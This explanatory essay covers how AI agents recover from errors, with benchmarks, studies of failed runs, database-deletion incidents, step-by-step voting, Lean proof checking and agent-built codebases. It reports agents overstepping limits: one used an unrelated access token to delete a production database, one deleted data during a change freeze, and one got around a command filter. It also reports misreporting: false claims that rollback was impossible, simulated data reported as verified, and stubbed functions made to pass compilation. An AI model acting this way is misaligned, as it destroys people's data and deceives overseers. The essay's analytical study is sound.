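| Which action was wrong | 2% | 2% |
| What the action had changed and how to repair it | 11% | 5% |

A complete recovery meant correcting the error, finishing the task and, where there was a user, telling the user about the error. Among the open models that had a repair plan and corrected the error, the first correction took a median of two model calls in customer service and the apps, and one in BFCL. This is close to the single step in the rework formula for an error caught at once.

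That median leaves out the many runs that never corrected anything. Dokme and colleagues also divided all the calls by the number of complete recoveries, using only the customer-service and BFCL errors for which they had found a fix in advance. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls per complete recovery, Gemma-4-31B needed 27 and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415. A typical run took 7 to 12 calls, so the differences between models come mainly from how often they failed.

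Telling most models which action was wrong made no difference, so better diagnosis alone may not make late errors easy to fix. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception. In customer service, it corrected 24% of the errors with no help, 29% when told that there was an error, 37% when told which action was wrong, and 42% when given a plan.

The 129 saved states all come directly after an error, so the main results don't show the effect of finding an error later. For 30 of the BFCL runs, the researchers also checked, state by state, how long the agent's tools could still have corrected the error. Correction was possible until the end in 14 runs and became impossible at the wrong action itself in nine. In the other seven, the researchers could not tell. So in the 23 settled runs, finding the error sooner would not have changed whether the agent could correct it. In one of the nine, the user had asked the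 agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist, and it placed an order to buy a share instead. The agent could cancel the order, but no tool could remove it from the record.

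## What returning to an earlier state does not repair

When an error is found late, returning the agent to a state saved just before the error helps only if the agent then does something different and the saved state covers everything the error changed. Wang and colleagues looked for both conditions in 95 failed runs and judged that going back would have been enough in 35.

### How an AI annotator traced the failures

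Most of the runs (88) come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts by teams of agents to answer questions that need web research and other tools. In 29 of these runs the team was Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The other 59 used CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of expert agents for each question. Counting each message as one step, the median Magentic-One run had 33 steps and the median CaptainAgent run had nine. The remaining seven runs come from a second collection.

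Claude, Anthropic's model, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields, including where the error entered, whether anything contradicted it, how the agents responded, and whether restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs, and the study has no human annotations made with the same protocol.

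There is one outside check on Claude's choices, because people had already marked the decisive step in every Who&When run. Without seeing those labels, Claude chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs and came within one step in 52 (59%). Agreement within one step was 66% in the CaptainAgent runs, but two steps picked at random from a nine-step run would be that close 31% of the time. The 45% agreement in the Magentic-One runs is more impressive, since chance would give about 9% over 33 steps. When Claude disagreed with the human labels, it usually placed the error earlier, by a median of three steps, because the plan already contained the mistake that the marked step carried out.

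### Evidence that nobody used

In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. Zhao and colleagues and Shen and colleagues also found early errors, using other methods. The median gap between the error and its symptom was 67% of the run's length. This gap is long because Wang and colleagues define the symptom as the step at which the team gives its wrong final answer or the run ends, so the gap is close to whatever was left of the run. The median gap was 5 steps for CaptainAgent and 18 for Magentic-One, and the longest was 126.

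The agents could often have found the error much sooner. In 68 runs (72%), there was evidence against the error before the symptom appeared, and in 32 of those the evidence was there from the moment the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

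The agent that had erred or its orchestrator flagged a deviation in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three, for a total of 29 runs (31%). Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another try. Four responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it.

That zero is weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because the sample contains only failures, and the annotator looked in each for an error whose consequences reached the end. Zhao and colleagues found that recoveries are common, but a team that removed its error and then succeeded could not appear in this sample. The records are more useful for showing how the responses failed. They typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

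### Faults that a restore would replay

The annotator judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs (59%), the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or the rule for when to stop, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a restore would repeat it. In the other four, the error had reached shared state that a local restore does not cover.

Faulty briefs are the clearest example. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its experts a garbled or substituted version of the task, so they never saw the real question. Going back to any state after the handoff leaves the team with the wrong question. Going back further helps only if the manager writes a better brief.

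A saved state also cannot show that anything is wrong, so something else has to find the error first. Wang and colleagues listed the controls that would have both detected each error and reached the affected state. Saved states qualified in just one of the 95 runs. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents had ignored qualified in 70, and a written contract fixing the task's goal and limits at the start qualified in 64.

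All of these judgments come from reading records, and nobody restored the runs to see what would happen. "Replay" is probably too strong a word, because a model can give different answers to the same question. When Shen and colleagues restarted an agent from just before a misleading file search, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts. The 35 and 56 are also rough because a second, unrelated fault contributed to the failure in 26 runs, and because 55% of the annotated Magentic-One runs ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a call from the orchestrator. The program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Some of those teams might have recovered if they had been able to continue.

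Zhuang and colleagues also tested rewinding the agent without the written notes on its failed attempt. It completed 51.2% of the engineering assignments this way, compared with 87.8% when it had the notes and 62.2% when it always carried on. Going back without knowing what had gone wrong was therefore worse than never going back. But the agent still finished about half of the assignments, so returning without new information doesn't always mean repeating the failed attempt.

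In the made-up run with an error at step 10, suppose the agent returns to the state just before the error and has a chance c of choosing correctly on each attempt. Each attempt takes 1 + D steps, one for the choice and D (the discovery delay) before anyone can tell whether it was right. If the agent repeats this until it succeeds, the expected number of steps is (1 + D)/c.

| Chance of a correct choice after returning | Steps redone, error found after 2 steps | Steps redone, error found after 80 steps |
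|---|---|---|
| Certain | 3 | 81 |
| 80% | 4 | 101 |
| 25% | 12 | 324 |
| 10% | 30 | 810 |

Returning to a saved state does not shorten the delay before an error is found, so each repetition of the mistake stays hidden as long as the first one did. In each row, finding the error late takes 27 times as many steps as finding it early, but the difference grows from 78 steps to 780. With saved states, late discovery wastes few steps if the error was a slip that the agent is unlikely to repeat. If the error is in the plan, the agent needs to learn what was wrong with the plan, and the sooner it does, the fewer steps each new attempt wastes.

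No run in the sample changed a system outside the agents' control, so the study has no case in which returning to an earlier state would have fixed the agents' work but left damage elsewhere.

### How a missing file led to a deleted database

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On February 26, 2026, he lost the courses' production database in such a case. It held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He published an hour-by-hour account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, in the newsletter alexeyondata.

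Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed his cloud equipment with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, networks and databases to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of what it has created. Claude advised him to give the new site its own Terraform setup, but he added the site to the one that ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

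At about 10 p.m., Claude Code ran Terraform on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform treated the whole system as missing and began to rebuild it. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalled that the plan listed about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He said the agent was already carrying it out because he had turned off its permission prompts. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. By then Terraform had created some duplicates, and he told Claude to find and delete only those.

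While the agent worked, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on the old computer, including the state file, and copied it to the new one. Claude Code unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and he did not notice. The agent then proposed running Terraform's destroy command instead of deleting items one at a time, saying this would be cleaner and simpler. This seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let it go ahead. But the command removes everything that Terraform manages, and the state file now described the production system.

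The archived file was the accurate one. If the agent had run the same command before unpacking it, Terraform would have removed duplicates. The command became destructive because the agent had restored a correct earlier record.

Grigorev discovered the deletion when the course site would not load. At about 11 p.m. the database, the network, the servers and the automatic nightly backups he had counted on were gone. Around midnight he upgraded his AWS support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and support replied in about 40 minutes. AWS had found a copy of the database that he could not see in his own account. It restored that copy about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table held 1,943,200 rows.

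He could not have relied on this. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, the service deletes a database's automatic backups along with it unless the customer chooses to keep them, and recovery through support "might be possible" for up to six days. If nobody had visited the site for a week, he might have learned of the deletion too late.

### What an earlier look would have changed

The loss began with a small setup mistake on a new laptop (Fortune, 2026), but Grigorev caught the mistake within minutes, and by itself it had left him only some duplicates to clear away. The table shows what checking at each point would have revealed.

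| When someone looks | What they would see | What is left to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before Terraform first builds anything | A plan to create about 100 resources | Fetch the state file |
| During the building, when Grigorev did look | Some duplicates | Delete the duplicates |
| After the agent unpacks the archive | A list of deletions that includes the production database | Separate the two state files and delete the duplicates |
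| After the destroy command | A site that will not load | A day's outage and a possible permanent loss |

The third check would have taken one command. *terraform destroy command*, a documentation page from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, describes an option that lists the proposed deletions without carrying them out. The fourth check came almost at once, but too late to prevent the deletions.

Returning Claude Code to an earlier point would not have recovered Grigorev's database either, only his conversation. Anthropic explains that its rewind function undoes edits made with Claude Code's own file tools, but not changes made by shell commands or outside the session.

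He now reads every plan and runs every command himself, which uses up some of the time the agent had saved him. His other safeguards need less attention. He turned on deletion protection, a setting that makes AWS refuse to delete a database until someone switches it off, and he exports a nightly backup to storage that Terraform does not control. Deletion protection would have stopped the destroy command from deleting the database even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. He does not trust filters that block particular commands, because he has read of an agent that got around one by writing a short program to do the same thing.

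### Where the cost jumps

The rework formula for a late error needs another term to cover this case:

cost = 1 + s × D + L

Here L is the loss from an irreversible action. It is zero if someone finds the error before the action and the full amount afterward. Suppose the error comes at step 10 and the agent deletes a database at step 12. Finding the error at step 11 means redoing at most two steps, while finding it right after step 12 means redoing at most three and losing the database. If the deletion comes at step 95 instead, the error can go unnoticed for 80 steps without the database being lost. Even a short delay can therefore add the full loss, because L depends on whether someone finds the error before the action.

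The delay was shorter still at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its coding agent hit a credential mismatch during a test task, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the production database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call deleted both the database and the backups stored with it, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. A monitor that reads a run every few steps could not have caught the deletion in time once it began.

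PocketOS got its data back as well. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares both cases with one from July 2025, in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback restored the data. In all three cases the data survived in a layer that the agent could not reach, so the size of L depended on arrangements that had nothing to do with the agent. Such arrangements can also change when the jump happens. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, PocketOS's cloud provider responded by extending a policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, which gives a customer two days to find the error before the deletion takes effect.

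These incidents made the news because they were dramatic, and they don't show how often agents do such things. But Rahman and colleagues warn that the kind of unsafe action they found in their test runs could also delete a production database.

Returning to an earlier state cannot undo some effects, such as the leak of a password or access key. The owner can replace the key, but other people may already have read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 reports of agents harming files or exposing them to harm, and in 17% of them the agent had leaked a secret of this kind.

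Recovery can also cause new damage. Suppose an agent charges a customer for a subscription and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and tries again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of failure with two small open models in 12 business tasks. Simple retrying duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. In the subscription task, the customer paid twice in 60% of trials.

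Wang and colleagues cite a test in which even frontier models repeated a pending or redelivered change in 56 to 74% of cases. They note that returning to a saved state carries the same risk, because the restored agent may have no record of a payment it already made, and the server can treat a slightly reworded request as a new one.

A payment service can prevent duplicate payments by accepting a key with each request and ignoring any request whose key it has already received. Sah and colleagues found no duplicates in the tasks where the server supported such keys. In five tasks where nothing on the server blocked a repeat, simple retrying duplicated the effect in every trial.

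## A million-step run with every step checked

Checking every step before the next one begins keeps errors from spreading, but it means paying to check the correct steps too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of this checking on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the paper's system, MAKER, made all of them without a mistake.

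The model that MAKER used gets about 0.22% of moves wrong. By the p^N formula, its chance of completing the puzzle without checks is about 1 in 10^1003.

### One call for each move

MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the prompt for the following move. Since no call includes the earlier conversation, the total amount of text the model reads grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

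MAKER samples several answers for each move and counts identical answers as votes. It accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes. With k = 3, the first three answers settle a move if they all match. If one of them differs, the majority answer needs two more votes to lead 4 to 1.

MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format before it counts as a vote, and asks again instead of trying to repair it. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers. In one long answer, the model misread which disks were on top, concluded there were three legal moves when there was only one, and went in circles until it ran out of tokens.

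Such answers are so rare that discarding them hardly changes the average error rate. Discarding them matters more for steps on which several answers go wrong together. If errors were independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. Both were wrong much more often with a loose length limit and a program that repaired bad formatting, and the stricter filter removed some of these cases.

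### The price of a million checks

Let p be the chance that one answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree with one another. The chance that voting picks the right answer is then p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). For s steps, the chance that every one is right is

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 0.9978 and a million steps, the chance of success, P, is 0.6% for a margin of 2 and 98.9% for a margin of 3. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a run a thousand times as long would need a margin of 4 for a 95% chance of success.

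If one answer costs c, the expected cost of the run is about

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

At p = 0.9978 the formula gives 3.01 answers per move, or about 3.2 million calls over the full run. When MAKER discards some answers, the number of calls has to be divided by the share it keeps.

The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, and the margin was 3. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* projects a cost of about $3,500 but does not give the final bill. At the same price per call, a run without votes would have cost about $1,200 and almost certainly failed, so catching errors immediately roughly tripled the cost.

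The cost of the run depends heavily on the model's error rate. The smaller gpt-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token as gpt-4.1-mini, but it got 36% of moves wrong. With it, the run would have needed a margin of 29 and cost about $41,900. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors than gpt-4.1-mini and would have cost $9,400. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, had a projected cost of only $1,700, but the team found the service that ran it less reliable.

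### Voting on longer blocks

MAKER could also have asked for several moves at a time and voted on the whole block. For blocks of m steps, Meyerson and colleagues estimate the expected cost as

c × s × k / (p^(m − 1) × (2p − 1))

A vote for the right answer now requires every step in the block to be right, so m appears as an exponent. The table gives the expected number of steps the model has to carry out for a made-up task of 1,000 steps, if it gets each step right 99% of the time. The last two columns replace voting with a perfect test at the end of each block that adds no steps. In the first, the test only detects failure, and in the second, it also identifies the first wrong step.

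| Steps per block | Voting, margin of 3 | Test, redo the whole block | Test, redo from the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,060 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 3,350 | 1,110 | 1,060 |
| 100 | 8,280 | 2,730 | 1,510 |
| 500 | 461,000 | 152,000 | 3,530 |
| 1,000 | 70 million | 23 million | 6,060 |

The voting column uses a margin of 3 throughout. The paper's formula would allow a margin of 2 for blocks of 10 or 100 steps, because it counts only one possible wrong answer per block. But a block can go wrong at any of its steps, so a margin of 2 seems too small.

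The chance of getting every step right in a 500-step block is 0.66%, so the model needs about 152 attempts to produce one correct block, and voting requires three correct blocks. The number of steps needed grows much faster than the length of the block. Redoing a block once takes only 500 steps, but the new attempt can contain new errors, which becomes more likely as the block gets longer.

If the test identifies the first wrong step, the model can keep the work before it, and even with 1,000-step blocks the run takes only about six times as many steps as it does when every step is checked. Most of the steep increase in the other columns comes from discarding good work because nobody knows where the error is.

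Blocks cost little extra as long as they are much shorter than the average gap between errors, which is 100 steps in the example and about 455 for gpt-4.1-mini. By the formula, voting on blocks of 100 moves would have raised MAKER's cost by about a quarter, to $4,350. Blocks of 1,000 would have cost nine times the original amount, and blocks of 10,000 about $13 trillion. These figures assume the same error rate per step at every block length. Meyerson and colleagues expect the rate to rise as the model's own output gets longer, which would make long blocks even more expensive.

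### Where voting stops working

The method needs a correct plan from the start. MAKER's prompt instructed the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and on the other turns to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post from the company whose lab led the work, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". The researchers acknowledge that a short program could do the same, but they chose the puzzle to test execution alone.

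Wang and colleagues found a fault in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule in most of the failed runs they examined. Voting on each step would only have made the execution of a faulty plan more accurate. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version in which the model also votes on how to divide a problem. It solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits, but multiplication still has a single checkable answer.

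Voting works only if correct answers are similar enough to be counted as the same answer. Two correct programs may differ in every line, and the vote then counts them as different answers. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five attempts added only 2 percentage points on a set of programming problems and half a point on a set of tool-calling tasks. Running each program against a test avoids this problem, if a test exists.

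The most serious limit is that repeated answers can share a mistake. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), N answers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ count as only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight answers count as 2.6 votes, and adding more answers never raises the total above 3.3. Giving each attempt a different strategy did not solve this problem.

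*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured the effect across different models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) found that three samples from one model can also do worse than a single call, with 77.4% against 78.5% on questions about videos.

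Towers of Hanoi with a given strategy is a favorable case for voting. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that failures on a similar version of the puzzle are consistent with small random errors accumulating, and voting removes errors of this kind. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues sampled 10,000 steps twice and found no step that was wrong both times. But each sample contained only about 22 errors, too few to reveal a handful of unusually difficult steps.

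Step 10,241 of the run was one such step. It took 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg with the largest first, and some answers mistook the first disk in the list for the top one, so they moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The paper's sample answers show two versions of this mistake, with the same move but different resulting positions. This split the wrong votes, which probably helped the right answer win.

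If answers to a single step are right only 60% of the time, voting with a margin of 3 picks the right one 77% of the time, and a margin of 10 picks it 98% of the time. If they are right 40% of the time and the wrong answers agree, a margin of 10 picks the right one only 2% of the time. In that case, a larger margin makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and the vote count doesn't reveal the error.

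### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has a stronger kind of check, the formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as a proof checked exhaustively down to the fundamental rules of logic. A formal proof removes the choice to defer checking. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of solving problems with AI, reports that an unchecked wrong result passes unnoticed into later work and that the greatest losses came when a check was deferred, though this is the experience of a single project.

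Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel examines each proof and rejects any step that does not follow. Unlike a vote, this check doesn't require several answers to agree, and a proof can take any valid route. The check is also quick to repeat. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one checker takes about 100 seconds to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

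On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude, and it ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that by the next day all 175,187 files had compiled and passed the kernel, and that a second, independently written checker had found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the results depend. These checks showed that the proof's steps were valid without requiring anyone to understand it.

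Checkers can have bugs. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The independent checker Nanoda also accepted it, so here too a second check repeated the first one's mistake. Lean's developers have since added a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

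A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the one people meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would come to light when nobody could prove the statement, but an error that left the statement true but weaker would not come to light that way. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had not said that it did.

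This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

Other statements are much harder to check. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked its definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since garbled definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

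## Large agent-written codebases that correct errors after merging

MAKER settled each move before starting the next. Some teams that build software with agents instead let them merge changes (add them to the shared version of the code) with few checks that can block a change, and fix errors afterward. The people who ran these projects say that correcting errors late takes few resources, and they produced enough code to make the claim worth taking seriously.

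### A million lines at OpenAI

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started a software product from an empty repository, with a rule that people would write none of the code. The company's coding agent, Codex, wrote all of it, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that five months later the repository held about a million lines and the agents had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code). Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven by the end.

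The repository has "minimal blocking merge gates". When a test fails only intermittently, the team often merges the change and reruns the test later. Lopopolo explains that agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, and that in such a system "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Lopopolo writes that this practice is often the right tradeoff for this team but would be irresponsible where throughput is low.

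Merging before checking is better when q × x < w, where w is the loss from holding up each change for a check, q is the share of changes with an error the check would catch, and x is the extra loss from correcting such an error after the merge instead of before it. If a review takes a person 15 minutes and would catch an error in one change in ten, merging first is better as long as correcting an error late takes less than 150 extra minutes. At OpenAI, waiting uses people's time and correcting mostly uses agents' time, so x is small. If a person has to hunt for the error, or a customer loses data, x can be very large.

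Few gates blocked merges, but the code still went through many checks. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve it. Programs enforce architectural rules, such as which layers of the code may depend on which, and their error messages explain how to fix violations. Codex can also start the application, reproduce a bug, and record one video of the failure and another of the fix. The agents therefore probably catch many errors before a merge without making anyone wait, and the team mainly postpones human judgment.

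Postponing corrections created a lot of cleanup work at first. Codex copies the patterns it finds in the code, including poor ones, and the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The engineers averaged 3.5 pull requests each per day, so an eight-hour Friday works out to nearly half an hour of cleaning per pull request. This did not scale, so the team wrote its preferences into the repository as mechanical rules and scheduled background Codex tasks that look for violations and propose small repairs. Most of these take a person less than a minute to review, and they merge automatically. Another recurring agent searches for outdated documentation.

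Lopopolo compares such flaws to a high-interest loan, which is better to repay continuously in small amounts, and says that the new routine catches bad patterns daily instead of letting them spread for days or weeks. So the post that calls corrections cheap also describes them as growing dearer with delay. Copying is enough to explain this. Suppose agents copy a poor pattern once every ten days, on average, for as long as it stays in the code, and copy its copies at the same rate. The number of places to repair then depends on how long each one lasts:

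| Average days before removal | Places to repair per original mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 10 or more | No limit |

The copying rate is invented, but the overall pattern does not depend on it. Correcting flaws after merging takes little work as long as the team removes them faster than agents copy them. Once agents copy flaws faster than that, the team never catches up.

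A flaw that nobody copies can still create extra work each time an agent encounters it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested agents with outdated lines in the files that tell them how to work in a repository. In 133 runs an agent followed an outdated path, and in 130 of them it still reached the right place, mostly by searching. The agents did not correct the file, but nobody had asked them to. With an outdated test command, Claude Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. Until someone makes the one-line fix, later runs will keep needing about two extra calls each.

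In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, objected that the measures in Lopopolo's post all concern the code's internal quality and that the post doesn't explain how the team verifies the code's behavior. The videos and the running application partly answer this objection. But Lopopolo doesn't report how many errors reached users or how long repairs took, and says the team does not yet know how the architecture will hold up over years.

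### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents build a web browser as a research project. The company's first report, quoted in Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), describes hundreds of agents writing more than a million lines. In the system's eventual design, described in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, planning agents divide the project into tasks, and each worker agent completes one task on its own copy of the code. The system ran for a week without anybody intervening, and at its peak the agents made about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour.

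At one stage the team required the code to be fully correct before every commit. A typo or a changed interface then halted the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix unrelated things, and many got in one another's way trying to fix the same error. The team dropped the rule and let agents carry on, expecting another agent to fix the problem soon. Lin writes that the error rate stayed "small and constant". The team also removed a single agent that checked and combined the other agents' work, because it had become a bottleneck.

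Simple arithmetic shows why the strict rule failed. Suppose that 1% of those 1,000 commits an hour break something and that each break lasts 15 minutes. On average, 2.5 errors are then open at any moment, and if they arise independently, the code is completely clean only about 8% of the time. Under the strict rule, the agents would spend most of the week waiting, though each error is small and short-lived. The same arithmetic explains the constant rate. The number of open errors is the number introduced per hour multiplied by the hours each one lasts, so it stays level only while the agents fix errors as fast as they introduce them. Lin doesn't report how many errors are introduced per hour or how long they last, and suggests that a release would still need a separate copy of the code, which an agent regularly puts through a quick repair pass.

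The first version of the browser had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and this mistake was not fixed along the way. Lin blames the original instructions. The mistake resembles the faulty plans that Wang and colleagues found in most of their failed runs. When a plan is faulty, every agent can still do its own task correctly, and no failing test points to the plan.

A later run did recover from a very large change, which split the code into many self-contained packages and left the repository heavily broken. The agents got it working again in a few days. Cursor's runs typically peaked at several hundred agents, though, so those few days may have meant around a thousand agent-days of work.

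Nobody depended on the browser, which Lin says Cursor never meant for outside use. R&D World quotes an account that closely matches the project. In that account, the agents wrote 1.3 million lines in six days, and the browser could display Google's home page, but there were "a lot of bugs at the end". Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Fortune that he "wouldn't download it".

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

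Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, joined Anthropic when it bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he had agents translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days, used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and cost about $165,000 at public prices.

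The agents left most of the checking until late. While they translated the 1,448 files, Sumner forbade them to run the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can execute, because it was slow and they shared a machine. Two other agents reviewed every change, but when the translation was finished, none of it worked. The checks then came in this order:

| When | What did the checking | What it found |
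|---|---|---|
| Before each commit | Two reviewing agents | Errors that compile, such as freeing the same memory twice |
| After the translation | The compiler | About 16,000 errors |
| Once Bun ran | Its existing tests | 972 failing test files, cut to 23 in two days |
| After the merge | Not stated | 19 known regressions, or things that used to work |

Sixteen thousand errors would be a disaster for one programmer, but the compiler gives the file and line of each one, so the agents could sort the list by package and divide it up. Finding the origin of an error, which was so hard for the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study when the error came late, took almost no effort here. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the old program and the port, and they make more than a million comparisons. For nearly every behavior they cover, the old program had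 already supplied the right answer. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he reports that the agents skipped or deleted none.

The tests had gaps and missed the regressions. In one, the Zig code did necessary work inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. The compiler keeps the equivalent Rust assertion in debug builds, which worked, but removes it from the version that users receive. That version skipped the work, so pages stopped updating properly during development. In another, an agent entered a temporary number and commented that a later phase would replace it, but none did. The number cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects reached. Bun also crashed on some text with an odd number of bytes, and it displayed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

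Sumner had fixed all 19 by July 8, eight weeks after the merge. The repairs shown in the post are short, some a single line, but the post does not say how long it took to find the causes. The errors also reached a released product, because Claude Code had used the new Bun since June 17. Willison (2026) found Bun's unreleased version number inside an installed copy of Claude Code. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" the change.

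Sumner ported Bun to Rust to find errors earlier, so it would be odd to treat the project as a case for late discovery. The old code kept producing memory errors that surfaced only when somebody ran it, or after a merge. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors before the program can run. "For stability issues, knowing as early as possible is best," Sumner writes.

Sumner also checked early wherever a mistake would have multiplied. He began by discussing with Claude for about three hours how to translate each kind of code, then produced a written guide and ran a trial on three files. Errors in the instructions still got through. The agents were told to make the code compile, and they began replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and a few hours later the behavior had stopped. Watching the run was useful here because sixty-four agents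 working from one bad instruction can do a lot of damage in a few hours.

### Agents that extend their own code

Bun's agents had an old program to copy, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to design a program themselves and then keep building on that design. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add other languages, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, then three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later.

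At each stage the agent receives only the new requirements and its own earlier code, without the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests or their results. The tests check only what the program does, so the agent can organize the code as it likes.

None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. That measure is strict, because the tests from earlier stages still count. Counting only each stage's new tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1%. These are the averages over the models:

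| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stages where all the core features worked | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Tests of detailed behavior passed | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Tests of error handling passed | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Highly complex functions per program | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| Cost of the stage, relative to the first | 1 | 2.2 |

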